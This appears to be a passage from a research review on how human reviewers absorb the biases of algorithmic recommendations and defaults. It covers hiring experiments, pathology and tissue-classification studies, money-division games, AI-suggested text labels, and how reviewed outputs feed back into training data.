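A reviewer who first estimates a risk of 40, sees a score of 60 and settles on 50 has moved halfway towards the score, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues note that 0.5 is a common benchmark for rational use of independent, well-intentioned advice. People tend to move only about 30% of the way towards advice, so the pathologists' weight of 0.44 may be closer to the benchmark than is usual.

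The right weight depends on who is more reliable. If the reviewer and the algorithm are both right on average, and their errors are unrelated, the most accurate combination gives the algorithm this weight:

weight on algorithm = reviewer's error² ÷ (reviewer's error² + algorithm's error²)

Here "error" means the typical size of a miss, measured as a standard deviation. If the reviewer and the algorithm have equal errors, the algorithm's number should get a weight of one half. If the reviewer's error is twice the algorithm's, the weight should rise to 0.8. A dice roll contains no information about the case, so its weight should be zero, and any movement towards it is anchoring in the strict sense.

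Anchoring on an algorithm's score and updating on it sensibly can produce the same answer in a single case, so the difference only appears over many cases. Someone who updates sensibly gives the score more weight where it is reliable and less where they know something it leaves out. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* proposes that people use much the same weight every time, even when they have valuable information of their own. The pathologists, however, appeared to vary their weights. Their heavier reliance on the AI under time pressure could be reasonable, since a ten-second look makes an expert's own estimate less trustworthy. That would explain why time pressure mattered in the pathology study but not in Röseler and colleagues' experiments, where the anchors deserved little trust however long people had to decide.

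People can also give an algorithm too little weight. Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people responded too weakly to confident AI predictions, more because they overestimated their own information than because they distrusted the AI. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), an earlier experiment with professional radiologists, found that AI predictions did not improve performance on average. According to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and did not account for the overlap between its predictions and what they already knew.

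Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, call this second mistake correlation neglect. A reviewer and an algorithm that rely on the same arrest record tend to make the same errors, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

### A reasonable weight still passes on bias

Suppose a reviewer and an algorithm each estimate risk on a scale from 0 to 100. Both are right on average, both have a typical error of 10 points, and their errors are unrelated. A weight of one half is then ideal, and it reduces the typical error to about 7.1. (If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, it would fall only to 8.7.)

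Now suppose the algorithm overstates the risk of everyone in one group by 8 points but otherwise performs as before. The reviewer has no such bias and doesn't know about the algorithm's. The results depend on the weight the reviewer gives the score:

| Weight on the score | Bias in final estimates for that group | Typical error for that group | Typical error for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 10.0 | 10.0 |
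| 0.25 | 2 points | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| 0.5 | 4 points | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| 0.75 | 6 points | 9.9 | 7.9 |
| 1 | 8 points | 12.8 | 10.0 |

A reviewer who gives the score a weight of one half passes on half of its bias. The reviewer's estimates are still more accurate than they would be without the score, even for the group that the algorithm treats unfairly, so a reviewer who judged the score by whether it improved accuracy would keep using it. But the 4 points of bias passed on do not cancel out over many cases, as random errors tend to. If an agency investigates everyone with an estimated risk of 50 or more, it will investigate a person whom the reviewer alone would have put at 47 but the algorithm scores at 55, because the final estimate is 51.

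Giving the score less weight is an inefficient way to correct the bias. The weight that minimizes the typical error for the affected group is about 0.38, which still passes on 3 points of bias. Only ignoring the score removes all of it. Subtracting 8 points from that group's scores and keeping the weight at one half works better, but somebody must first find the bias.

The reviewer may also be biased. If the reviewer would overstate the same group's risk by 4 points without seeing the score, the final estimate overstates it by 6, the average of the reviewer's 4 and the algorithm's 8. That estimate is less biased than the algorithm's but more biased than the reviewer's own would have been. The two biases cancel only if the reviewer would understate the group's risk by as much as the algorithm overstates it.

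## Do reviewers correct a recommender that discriminates?

Researchers can test whether reviewers remove an algorithm's bias by showing similar people versions of the same software that they have biased differently, then measuring how much the final decisions change. In these experiments, pass-through, the share of the difference in bias that carries into the final decisions, has ranged from about 0.1 to about 1.

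### Ticks beside equally good candidates

In Wilson and colleagues' CV task, each participant filled four shortlists. All the candidates were men, and their names and club memberships, such as a post in an Asian student union, signalled their race. Participants filled the first shortlist without any software. On the other three, they saw a green tick beside each recommended candidate and a red cross beside the rest. The ticks were balanced on one of these shortlists, moderately biased on another and completely one-sided on a third.

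Half of the 16 jobs were high-status, such as nurse practitioner and sales engineer, and half were low-status, such as housekeeper and usher. To match the moderate bias to that of real software, the researchers had three language models rank thousands of CVs that combined the same work histories with different names and clubs. The models significantly favored White candidates over Black ones in 92% of tests, over Asian ones in 90% and over Hispanic ones in 73%.

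Only four candidates, two White and two non-White, were qualified for the three places, so a shortlist of qualified candidates always had two from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often White candidates were in the majority and how often the software favoured them.

| Software's recommendations | High-status jobs: software | High-status jobs: people | Low-status jobs: software | Low-status jobs: people |
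|---|---|---|---|---|
| None shown | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| White candidates only | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Mostly White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Mostly non-White candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Non-White candidates only | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Pass-through was higher for the moderate versions than for the one-sided ones. For the one-sided versions, it was about 0.8 in high-status jobs, as mentioned above, and 0.7 in low-status jobs. For the moderate versions, it was about 1.1 in high-status jobs, where the software's share moved by 47 points between the two versions and the participants' share moved by 50. In low-status jobs, it was 0.9.

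A value above 1 would mean that people exaggerated the software's bias, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that. Wilson and colleagues could not statistically distinguish the participants' rates from the software's in any of the moderate versions. Participants may have followed the ticks about as often as they did in the one-sided versions. If each moderate shortlist favored one group or the other, following the ticks at that rate would produce a White majority in about 69% of high-status shortlists, not far from the 75% observed.

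With three interview places for four qualified candidates, each has a 75% chance of getting one if race makes no difference. When the software recommended only the White candidates for a high-status job, their chance rose to 95% and the other two candidates' chance fell to 55%. When it recommended only the non-White candidates, the figures swapped.

Participants lost nothing by following the ticks. The candidates were about equally good, participants earned a flat $8.65 however well they chose, and the software never recommended the unqualified applicant. Someone who can't separate four good CVs in four minutes needs some way to choose, and a green tick works as well as any other. The experiment therefore shows how bias spreads when candidates are close, which is common near the cut-off in real recruitment, but not that people would have interviewed a worse candidate on the software's recommendation.

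The researchers also discarded the 15% of shortlists on which participants chose the unqualified applicant, treating that choice as a sign of inattention. The results therefore describe people who were paying at least some attention. The researchers dropped another 429 shortlists because of an error in the first batch of recommendations, leaving 1,526.

### People who thought little of the advice

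After the task, just over half of participants rated the quality of the recommendations as good. Even those who rated it as poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to choose a White majority when the software recommended only non-White candidates for high-status jobs than when they had no software.

Some one-sided recommendations matched common stereotypes, favouring White men for high-status jobs and other men for low-status ones. Among participants who said the recommendations had not been important to them, these moved decisions by only 4 points on average, while recommendations that reversed the stereotypes moved them by 49. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people recognise the familiar kind of bias more easily and so can resist it. That is plausible, but the analysis was exploratory, and participants rated the recommendations' importance after making their decisions. Some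 may have called the advice unimportant because they had already noticed themselves ignoring it.

Half the participants took an implicit association test before the CV task and half took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people sort words and faces into paired categories. If they sort faster when "White" and "high status" share a key than when "Black" and "high status" do, they are said to associate White people with status. Employers often use such tests in bias training.

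People who took the test first made less stereotyped choices than people who took it last. For high-status jobs, they favoured Black and Hispanic candidates about 13 percentage points more often. The University of Washington announced this as a 13% drop in bias, which overstates the result. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. The pattern also combines all the shortlists, including those without software. It suggests that the test made people think about stereotypes in general, but does not show that they followed biased ticks less closely.

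Participants' test scores did not predict their decisions, nor did their stated beliefs about race or their hiring experience. If the test helped, it probably did so as a reminder.

### Professionals who knew about the bias

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, ran a similar experiment with people who make these decisions for a living. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from human resources and half from banking, for *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*.

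The applicants were real people whose performance had been measured in an earlier stage, when 528 members of the public spent five minutes adding up numbers and then played a trust game. In the game, each received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back. Recruiters had to pick the applicant who would solve more sums, and bankers the one who would repay more. Each professional made a choice for each of twelve pairs of applicants, knowing their gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. Most pairs differed in gender or nationality.

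The researchers trained two kinds of model on the applicants' results. The "fair" model used age, education, income and interview score. The "generic" model also used gender and nationality, and it learned to favour men strongly and Germans slightly. Removing the two characteristics reduced accuracy from about 92% to 85%. (It does not guarantee fairness in every sense, because a characteristic such as income can partly stand in for gender.)

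About a third of the professionals decided alone, a third with the fair model and a third with the generic one. The researchers explained to each group how its model worked, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Plus and minus signs on the screen beside each characteristic also showed what had raised or lowered an applicant's grade, so a professional using the generic model could see that it had raised a man's grade because he was a man.

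Most professionals gave the software little weight. Even when it graded one applicant two levels above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Reversing such a recommendation would raise the newly favored applicant's chance of being chosen from roughly 45% to 55%, a pass-through of about 0.1.

The professionals would have done better by following the recommendations. On their own, they chose no better than chance, and neither model improved their results. Bankers with the generic model got back 110 units on an average loan, but would have got back 120 by always following it. The applicants whom recruiters hired with that model solved 60 sums on average, while those it recommended solved 65. These gains may be overstated, because the researchers did not test the software on a separate group of applicants. The professionals also had little money at stake, roughly 40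 cents for a banker and 80 cents for a recruiter.

The professionals gave the fair and the generic model about the same weight. If they had been correcting for discrimination, they would have followed the generic model less, at least where gender or nationality had decided the grade. They also rated the two models as equally fair afterwards, despite the explanation, a comprehension check and the signs on every screen. However, the generic model was more profitable to follow. Some professionals may have trusted it less because it discriminated and others more because it paid better, and the two reactions could have cancelled out.

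### How a little influence reversed a preference

Without software, the professionals slightly favoured women, choosing a woman over an otherwise identical man about 54% of the time. This preference disappeared with the fair model. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the researchers' conference paper on the experiment, reports that the generic model turned it into a preference for men. The full report is more cautious and finds this reversal mainly among male professionals.

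A recommender with little influence can still reverse reviewers' preference if that preference is also weak. A strong recommendation moved the professionals' choices by about 5 points in either direction, while their own preference for women was about 4 points. If the recommender marked an applicant down two grades for being a woman, her chance of being chosen would fall from 54% to about 49%.

The fair model's effect is harder to explain this way. The model did not grade gender, so following its recommendations a tenth of the time should have left most of the preference in place. Perhaps the label "irrelevant" beside gender changed what people thought about, or perhaps some preference remained that the experiment was too small to detect.

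The results for nationality were different. The unaided professionals showed no clear overall preference between German and Italian applicants, although the German professionals leaned towards German applicants. The generic model shifted choices against Italians. The fair model did not change the German professionals' leaning, because software that ignores nationality does not stop a reviewer from considering it.

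Gaudeul and colleagues had also asked everyone beforehand which kinds of applicant they preferred. Those stated preferences affected choices by about the same amount with the fair model, the generic model and no model. The simplest reading is that the person's bias and the model's bias add up, as in the example of the reviewer who overstated a group's risk by 4 points before seeing the algorithm's score. The conference paper concludes that professionals followed the generic model more when it agreed with them, but that need not mean they trusted it selectively. Someone who already prefers men will agree with a model that prefers men more often than someone who doesn't, even if both give it the same weight.

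EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim well. Whether it supports the second depends on the comparison. Professionals with the generic model discriminated less than the model would have alone, because they mostly ignored it, but they treated women worse than unaided professionals did.

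### Why 0.8 in one study and 0.1 in the other?

The two experiments differ in so many ways that no single difference can take the credit.

How similar the candidates were probably matters a great deal. The American participants faced four applicants of nearly equal quality, so they could follow the software's recommendation without going against their own judgment. The European professionals compared applicants who differed on several characteristics. They had also just ranked those characteristics by importance and seen their ranking in a table, which gave them their own standard for judging the software's recommendations.

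The evidence that professional experience explains this is mixed. In the American study, people who had hired staff followed the ticks as much as people who had not. The European professionals may have had more confidence in their own judgment, and some said in later interviews that they were better than software at weighing individual circumstances. But recruiters don't normally guess how many sums a stranger can add up, and they did it badly. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) describes an experiment by Adam and colleagues on mental health emergencies, in which biased recommendations strongly influenced both experts and non-experts. Records from a Danish recruitment platform, examined in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), suggest otherwise and are discussed later.

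Pay may have made the Europeans think harder about each choice. In an experiment described earlier, people who stood to gain from accuracy overrode an AI's advice more often and became more accurate by doing so, but overriding made the Europeans less accurate. Nobody paid the American participants for good choices, and since their candidates were equally qualified, there would have been little to reward.

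The professionals who were warned about discrimination followed their model as much as those who were reassured. This is evidence against the explanation regulators might hope for, that the gap arose because the Europeans knew what their software did and the Americans did not. Any explanation of how software works, good or bad, may still make people more sceptical of it, but the experiment can't test this because everyone who used a model received an explanation. Noticing bias for oneself may work better than being told about it. Wilson and colleagues cite a study by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach in which the software's recommendations favoured German or Turkish candidates, and people relied on it less once they noticed the bias.

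The layout of the screen may have contributed too. Reviewers can follow a green tick at a glance, while a table of plus and minus signs encourages them to make comparisons and gives them several reasons to disagree. To find out which of these features explains why some reviewers nearly copied the recommendations and others nearly ignored them, someone would have to vary the features one at a time with the same candidates and reviewers.

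### The same screen with different models

The software itself can also make a difference, even when reviewers know nothing about it. Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, showed online workers eight short biographies with the names removed. Four were of people in one occupation, such as surgeon, and four were of people in a similar one, such as physician, with two men and two women in each group. Workers had to pick out the four surgeons, for example, so the task had right answers, unlike the Washington one.

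Some workers had no help. Others saw recommendations from a neural network, from a simpler "bag-of-words" model that weighs individual words and ignores their order, or from a program that chose at random. The screen looked the same for all three and showed no explanation of the recommendations.

Peng and colleagues measured bias as the share of women correctly picked minus the share of men correctly picked, so a positive gap favours women. The table gives the gap in percentage points for the three occupations where it was widest among people working alone.

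| Who decides | Paralegal | Surgeon | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | +9 | −6 | +10 |
| Neural network alone | +11 | −7 | +3 |
| People with the neural network | +3 | −3 | +2 |
| Bag-of-words model alone | +23 | −16 | +4 |
| People with the bag-of-words model | +15 | −16 | +7 |
| People with random recommendations | +7 | −13 | +3 |

With the neural network, none of the gaps remained large enough to rule out chance. With the bag-of-words model, people correctly identified female paralegals and male surgeons much more often than male paralegals and female surgeons, as the model did. Replacing the neural network with the bag-of-words model widened both the software's and the people's gaps for paralegals by 12 points, a pass-through of 1.

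The neural network's success is puzzling. For paralegals, people alone had a gap of 9 points and the network had one of 11, yet together they had a gap of 3. If people had simply averaged their own judgments with the network's, the gap would have been between 9 and 11. Either they reacted to the network in some more complicated way or chance played a part. The results for random recommendations suggest that chance had some effect. Those recommendations had no systematic bias to pass on, but the workers who saw them had a gap of 13 points for surgeons, about twice that of workers without help.

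The stronger evidence is that workers accepted the bag-of-words model's mistakes more often than the neural network's in all six occupations. They accepted 70% to 81% of the bag-of-words model's mistakes, depending on the occupation, and 50% to 66% of the neural network's. Their acceptance rate for the neural network's mistakes was seldom distinguishable from their rate for random ones.

Peng and colleagues think that people found the bag-of-words model easier to understand because it responds to revealing words much as a hurried reader would. They checked whether it simply agreed more often with what people would have chosen anyway, and found no significant difference between the two models. But that check covered all decisions together, so the bag-of-words model might still have made mistakes that look reasonable to a person, such as classifying a woman who writes about legal documents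 as a paralegal.

The models' advice also made people more accurate. People working alone correctly identified 52% to 61% of the target biographies, compared with 61% to 70% with the neural network and 66% to 75% with the bag-of-words model. People accepted the bag-of-words model's advice most often. An employer that looked only at accuracy would have chosen that model, even though it also made people the most biased for two occupations.

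The workers did this task in 2019, and both models are primitive compared with current ones. But the experiment still shows that two models of similar accuracy can affect the same reviewers quite differently, so an audit of the software alone may miss how much of its bias will reach the reviewers' decisions.

### Bias that outlasts the software

All these experiments measured decisions while people could see the recommendations. If reviewers were only deferring to the software, its influence should end when they stop using it, but if they were learning from it, they could keep its bias afterward.

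Vicente and Matute tested this with an invented disease. Participants looked at images of tissue made up of dark and light cells and decided whether each patient was ill. For half the participants, more dark cells than light meant illness, and for the other half, more light than dark did. Everyone practised until they could apply their rule. The bias built into the recommendations was towards a kind of error rather than a social group, which is an advantage because participants brought no existing prejudice to the task.

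In the first experiment, 169 psychology students classified 60 images, and half of the students saw a recommendation from a fictitious AI with each image. The AI was right about 50 images and wrong about the other ten, which all had 40% dark cells and 60% light. None of these ten appeared among the first ten images, so students could come to trust the AI before it made a mistake. Students without the AI judged most of the ten correctly, misclassifying 0.7 on average, while students with it misclassified 2.2. The AI's wrong recommendations thus caused about 1.5 extra mistakes per student.

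Students varied a good deal around this average. Many probably made no extra mistakes, while others copied most of the AI's mistakes. Those who made more mistakes also rated the AI as more accurate and more helpful.

The second experiment, with 199 people, added 25 images that everyone classified without help. People who had used the biased AI kept making its mistakes. They had evidently learned a faulty rule about the 40/60 images, much as a trainee might from a mostly reliable teacher. Deference alone, or anchoring on a number in view, does not easily explain these mistakes, because the AI was no longer making recommendations.

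Other work suggests that the effect is not limited to pictures of cells. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot found that people became more biased after repeatedly interacting with biased AI systems. This happened with several kinds of task and algorithm, including a widely used text-to-image generator. In a case study by Kwong and colleagues, practising clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeated exposure to a model's predictions. The researchers believe that the clinicians had intuitively worked out the model's criteria and adopted them.

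The newest test comes from the same laboratory as the tissue experiments. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) repeated the task in three further experiments, again found that people acquired the AI's bias, and also tried to prevent it. In one experiment with 175 students, they told some that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, some that it was right 80% of the time, and some nothing about its accuracy. The two figures are equivalent, but emphasising the errors did more to stop people from following bad recommendations and from keeping the bias afterwards.

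A general warning that AI can be biased or mistaken also helped in the second experiment. In the third, people who received both the warning and the AI's advice still made more mistakes than people who received only the warning. It made no significant difference whether the AI missed the disease or reported it where it was absent.

These warnings appear to have worked better than the one Gaudeul and colleagues gave their professionals, perhaps because the tasks differed. A student who doubts the AI can look at the image again to see which colour predominates, but a recruiter who doubts a grade cannot check how many sums an applicant will solve.

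It is unclear how long an acquired bias lasts. The students in the original experiments moved on to unassisted images in the same session and received no feedback. Feedback in ordinary work might have helped them relearn the rule, but many reviewers get little of it. If such a reviewer has absorbed a tool's preferences, withdrawing the tool will not make them decide as they did before. The harm also becomes harder to measure, because the reviewer's unaided decisions are no longer independent of the software. Wilson and colleagues avoided this problem by having everyone fill the first shortlist before seeing any recommendations. An employer that wants a similar baseline has to collect it before introducing the software.

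## What happens when the default expresses a value?

If a pathologist follows a bad AI estimate of the percentage of tumour cells, a second test can reveal the error. But when software proposes how much money a person ought to share with a stranger, or whether a remark about vaccines expresses hope, reviewers can compare the answer only with their own view, because no test can settle the question. To find out whether reviewers change a proposed answer to match their own view, researchers compare people who start from a preset answer with similar people who start from none.

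### Dividing money with a stranger

*Training and Oversight of Algorithms in Social Decision-Making* describes an online experiment in which 1,290 people divided money, with real payments at stake, between themselves and an anonymous other person. The task measures social value orientation, which is how much weight someone gives to another person's payoff compared with their own. In the standard version, people make six choices. One of them is a scale that runs from 100 for themselves and 50 for the other person to 50 for themselves and 100 for the other. Researchers average the amounts over all six choices and convert them into an angle:

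angle = arctan [(average for other − 50) ÷ (average for self − 50)]

Someone who always takes as much as possible scores within 8 degrees of zero, someone who always picks the most equal split scores about 37 degrees, and neither score is a mistake.

Some participants saw the questions with nothing preselected. Others saw a selfish or a generous division preselected for each question and could change it. The researchers also varied whether the task involved an algorithm. When it did, participants without defaults supplied the algorithm with training data, and those with defaults oversaw a system that already selected selfish or generous divisions.

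| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Algorithm without defaults vs no algorithm and no defaults | No significant difference |
| Algorithm's generous defaults vs algorithm without defaults | No significant difference |
| Algorithm's generous defaults vs the same defaults without an algorithm | No significant difference |
| Algorithm's selfish defaults vs algorithm without defaults | Significantly more selfish |
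| Algorithm's selfish defaults vs algorithm's generous defaults | Significantly more selfish |

Only the algorithm's selfish defaults shifted people's choices. Concluding that people follow selfish defaults because an algorithm proposes them would require a difference between the algorithm's selfish defaults and the same defaults without an algorithm, and the researchers do not name that comparison among the significant ones. The results also do not establish that selfish defaults are stronger than generous ones, because one effect can pass a significance test and another fail it even when the two are about the same size.

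Participants thought the selfish defaults had influenced them less than the generous ones, the opposite of what the comparisons suggest. Perhaps keeping a generous default feels like giving in, because it costs them money, while keeping a selfish one feels like a choice they would have made anyway. An organisation could not have found the problem by asking these participants whether the defaults had swayed them.

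Most participants also chose to let the algorithm they had just used make a second decision of this kind on its own, so having a chance to correct it evidently did not put them off.

### Does selfishness spread more easily than generosity?

A shared-resource game gives a better view of the asymmetry, because it compares both kinds of default with no default and tracks the effects over time. Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025), in *From self-interest to collective action*, put 412 people into groups of four. In each of ten rounds, every player took between 1 and 30 tokens from a common pool. A player who took x tokens when the whole group took X earned:

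payoff = x × (2.3 − 0.025X)

Taking more tokens increases a player's share but makes every token worth less. Each player earns 13.2 units if all four take 11 tokens, and nothing if all four take 23. But a player who takes 23 while the others take 11 earns 20.7.

For the first five rounds, some groups saw 11 tokens filled in as their choice and others saw 23. Changing the number took a click and a selection from a menu. A control group had to pick its own number in every round, and the other groups had to do so in the last five. No algorithm was involved. The table gives the average number of tokens taken.

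| Default in rounds 1–5 | Rounds 1–5 | Rounds 6–10 (no default) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.93 | 16.72 |
| 11 tokens | 15.12 | 16.33 |
| 23 tokens | 18.78 | 16.91 |

The two defaults differed by 12 tokens and players' choices differed by 3.66, so pass-through was about 0.3. Most of it came from the self-serving default, which moved players about 40% of the way from the control group's average to 23 tokens. The generous default moved them about 16% of the way to 11. The self-serving default raised extraction for as long as players saw it, but the generous one made a clear difference only for the first two or three rounds.

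The game's incentives could explain this even if selfish defaults have no special power. If the other three players take 16 tokens each, which is about what people took without a default, the most profitable response is 22. The self-serving default was therefore nearly the best choice for a player who wanted to earn money, while following the generous one would have cost that player a quarter of the possible payoff. Players given a default of 11 also saw others taking more, which made the default harder to follow. The money-division task has a simpler version of the same incentive, since following a selfish default there also earns more money.

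The defaults influenced players even when they conflicted with the players' own values. Montero-Porras and colleagues had measured everyone's social value orientation beforehand, and players who scored as cooperative took more under the self-serving default than cooperative players in the control group did. The generous default briefly had the opposite effect on selfish players. Once the defaults were removed, the groups no longer differed significantly, whereas people in the tissue experiments kept making the AI's mistakes after it was gone. Players may have changed their choices under a default of 23 without learning anything about what they ought to do.

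Another possible reason for an asymmetry is that people feel less bad about letting a default produce a selfish outcome than about bringing it about themselves. *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?* (Gärtner and Sandberg, 2017) tested this in three experiments. In the first, 400 people in Copenhagen chose between 90 kroner for themselves and 10 for a stranger, or 70 kroner each. A box beside one option was already ticked. Half of the participants had to press a button to confirm the ticked option, while the other half could get it by letting a 40-second timer run out.

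When the selfish option was the default, 43.8% of participants chose it if they had to confirm it and 46.7% if they could just wait, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the ticked box had little effect on choices, so there was little selfishness due to the default to explain. Gärtner and Sandberg therefore strengthened the default in two further experiments with online workers. They replaced the ticked box with a statement that the participant and another worker would "receive the following bonus payments", $1.05 and $0.05 respectively, and then offered the participant the chance to switch to $0.70 each.

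| Share choosing the selfish split | Second experiment (40 seconds) | Third experiment (20 seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| No default | 33.8% | 35.6% |
| Selfish default, must confirm | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| Selfish default, can just wait | 56.3% | 48.0% |

The selfish default raised selfish choices by 24 percentage points in the second experiment and by 10 in the third, where the increase was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.08). Being able to wait had no detectable additional effect in either experiment. In the waiting groups, about one in ten of the people who took the selfish split did so by letting the timer run out, but they seem to be people who would otherwise have pressed the button.

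These experiments suggest that selfish defaults influence people because the split is described as a payment they already have, not because they can accept it passively. This fits the endowment explanation better than one based on effort. An organisation that makes reviewers click "approve" should therefore not expect them to accept fewer selfish proposals than if the proposals took effect automatically, at least where reviewers know they have a choice and have time to make it. An effect of up to about ten points remains possible. The experiments do not show whether selfish defaults are stronger than generous ones, because the second and third had no generous default.

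A default can also make people less generous even when they don't follow it. In *How Noise Shapes Social Choice*, Höchtl, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment in which a person's decision took effect only with some probability, and otherwise a default did. When the default was likely enough to apply, generous people gave less, whether the default was generous or selfish. Reviewers who suspect that management will restore the algorithm's proposal may likewise act less on their own values.

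### Deciding what a text means

In money games, the influence of the default is hard to separate from self-interest. People who label texts usually gain nothing by choosing one label over another, so any shift towards a suggested label is easier to interpret. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, studied 410 online workers who read excerpts from community conversations. The main set of excerpts came from New York and concerned health and vaccine decisions during the pandemic. For each of 200 excerpts, five workers chose from 20 themes, such as "mistrust or skepticism" and "not wanting to get the virus". A theme counted if at least three workers selected it.

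Without help, workers' majority decisions included only 40% of the labels that GPT-4, an older language model, had assigned to the same excerpts. When workers could see GPT-4's labels, their majority decisions included between 81% and 87% of them, depending on how the labels appeared. Some workers saw the labels as text, some saw the same text with a note that the suggestions came from AI, and some found the labels already highlighted in the form. The note made little difference. Highlighting had its clearest effect on unanimity. The share of the model's labels that all five workers applied was 38% with highlighting, compared with 8% without suggestions.

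The workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions showed the usual signs of careful work. Excerpts took 66 to 79 seconds with suggestions and 54 seconds without, although part of the extra time was probably spent answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. Workers with suggestions failed simple comprehension checks no more often than unaided workers, and they felt more confident.

The suggestions also changed what a researcher would have concluded from the conversations. Unaided workers found 4 excerpts in which people said they had based their vaccine decision on data, making data the rarest of the personal motives. Workers who saw the suggestions found 19, which tied data for second place. A health department reading the second set of labels might reasonably have decided to publish more statistics.

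This doesn't prove that the unaided labels were better. The workers often disagreed with one another, and some may have missed themes that GPT-4 identified. *WhoSaidIt (2026)*, a project that labels what short texts reveal about their speakers, found similar omissions among annotators who had worked through more than 10,000 texts. An expert re-examined texts that the annotators and a language model had labelled differently. The labels the annotators had given were nearly always right, but in most categories they had missed many cases, often about half. For example, they had not labelled the Italian sentence for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as coming from a vegetarian. The expert looked only at disputed texts, so the annotators' overall record was probably better. The project still kept the model's suggestions, but hid them until the annotators had made a first judgment, so that it could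 tell an omission from a change of mind.

Reviewers also differ in how much of a suggestion they accept. In Beck, Eckman and colleagues' *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors, so this task did have right answers. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with less favourable attitudes overlooked fewer wrong figures and rejected more correct ones, but were more accurate overall. The pattern held after the researchers accounted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. They could not assign attitudes at random, however, so something else about the sceptics may have made them better checkers.

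The kind of error mattered too. Participants caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of numbers copied from the wrong cell of the table, but 31% of errors that required applying a definition, such as which emissions count towards a category. Subjective labels resemble this last group, except that no expert can later establish which label is correct. A sceptical reviewer's extra rejections therefore couldn't be scored as right or wrong. They would bring the labels closer to the reviewer's own reading, while an enthusiast's labels would stay closer to the model's.

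### When acceptance becomes training data

Organisations often keep reviewed outputs and use them to test the current model or train the next one. A record marked "theme approved" usually looks the same whether the reviewer would have chosen that theme independently or merely accepted it. Beck and colleagues point out that errors reviewers accept today can therefore carry over into the models that produce later suggestions for review.

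The first problem is in testing, where a model looks more accurate if it is scored against labels its own suggestions have influenced. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 with a measure called F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of a model's labels are right with how many of the right labels it finds. With no change to the model, GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from unaided workers and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. Seeing the same suggestions also makes workers agree with each other more, and researchers commonly treat such agreement as evidence that labels are reliable.

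*Divide, Cache, Conquer (2025)*, a paper on cheaper ways to label texts with language models, shows how easily this happens in ordinary research. Two annotators reviewed 40 fragments that a model had labeled for sentiment and emotion, and corrected the labels they disagreed with. They agreed with the model, and with each other, 70% to 80% of the time. The researchers also tried having the annotators work without the model's labels, but returned to the first procedure for another 160 fragments. Agreement measured this way includes both cases where the annotators shared the model's reading and cases where they merely found it acceptable.

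The effect of training on such records depends on pass-through. Suppose a model applies a theme to 30% of texts and people working alone would apply it to 10%. If reviewers pass on 80% of the difference, the reviewed labels put the theme at 26%. A new model that learns those labels perfectly starts at 26%, and after the next round of review the figure is 22.8%. With pass-through p, the gap after n rounds is:

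remaining gap = original gap × pⁿ

So the model's preference fades if reviewers keep their own views, but half of it remains after three rounds. The tissue experiments give reason to doubt that those views stay fixed. If reviewers' views move a tenth of the way towards the model's in each round, the two converge at about 17%. Even comparing the model with unaided reviewers would then show perfect agreement.

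Reviewed labels are a special case of a wider problem. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *Human bias in algorithm design*, argue that algorithms which learn people's preferences from their behaviour will get them wrong whenever psychological biases shape that behaviour. A research summary from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago gives the example of Facebook, where people reinforce the ranking when they click without much thought on whatever the site ranks highly. The research found a bias against members of other groups in Facebook's news feed, which learns from fairly automatic behaviour, but not in its friend suggestions, where people choose more deliberately. Reviewers' quick approvals are presumably closer to the automatic behaviour.

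People may also behave differently because they know that an algorithm is learning from them. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025) varied how much each person's decisions counted in training an algorithm that would make choices about money. When their own decisions were only a small part of the training data, people chose more selfishly, and the resulting models favoured selfish decisions. The financial incentives were the same, so the researchers attribute the change to diffused responsibility, meaning that people who contribute little of the data can tell themselves they aren't responsible for the algorithm's choices. Real training sets often combine the decisions of thousands of people, so many contributors could make the same excuse.

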